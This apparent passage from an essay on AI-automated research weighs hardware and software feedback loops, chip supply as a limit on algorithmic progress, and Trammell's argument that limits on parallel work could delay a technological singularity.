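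A software loop at 9 percent, when it needs 15 percent, has a strength of a little under 0.6. If we could add a hardware loop to it in the same way as above, the hardware loop would have to supply the other 0.4 or so. AI would have to do about 9 percent of hardware research if r is 5, and about 31 percent if r is 1.4. Combining two models like this is crude, but it suggests that hardware matters most when software is close to accelerating.

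### Whether software can run ahead of chips

A model can reasonably leave out hardware if software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. That isn't certain, because almost all the data on software progress come from years when computing power was also growing very fast.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes existing estimates of r too high for a world with few new chips. Some algorithms help only at large scale. They also cite Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who found that a software explosion wouldn't be possible if research experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether experiments have to grow this way is unknown. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from small ones, and AI might get better at making these predictions.

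Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capabilities = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capabilities from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. With A at 1,000, doubling T would raise capabilities to 40,000. If AI development works this way, the supply of chips would soon limit a burst of software progress, and further progress would depend on how fast chips can be manufactured.

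The truth is probably less extreme. They cite estimates that put algorithmic progress at 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 times a year for the largest, so software has improved at both scales. They also point out that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were buying more chips each year. If chips became scarce, companies would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need so many.

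### Research that more researchers can't speed up

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, makes a different objection, arguing that the usual models let enough extra research speed up progress by any amount. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

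His proposal is that useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work. In a factory, that technology might be a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. Three outcomes are possible after AI automates research:

1. The technology for dividing up work improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, and the usual models are right.
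2. It improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, and growth explodes later than the models predict.
3. It improves only fast enough to support steady growth, and automation raises the growth rate once without making it accelerate.

On this view, hardware's high r is necessary for acceleration but not sufficient. If chips had improved more slowly than research input grew, an explosion on fixed inputs would be impossible in Trammell's model. Chips improved faster, but that doesn't show how many researchers could use a pilot line at once.

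Trammell leaves open the possibility of an explosion, and he still expects automated research to speed up innovation a great deal. AI researchers can share everything they know, so a company could probably coordinate far more of them than it could human researchers. He also applies the argument to software, where one experiment often has to wait for another. Faster chips would shorten those waits, so slow manufacturing could hold back software in this way too.

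He suggests measuring the effect directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. His example problem is training a small language model more efficiently, but Lam Research's simulated etch would also suit the test. If a thousand agents needed nearly as many rounds of wafers as ten, modellers would have a reason to cap the speedup of process research. If the number of rounds kept falling as agents were added, they could set the cap higher.
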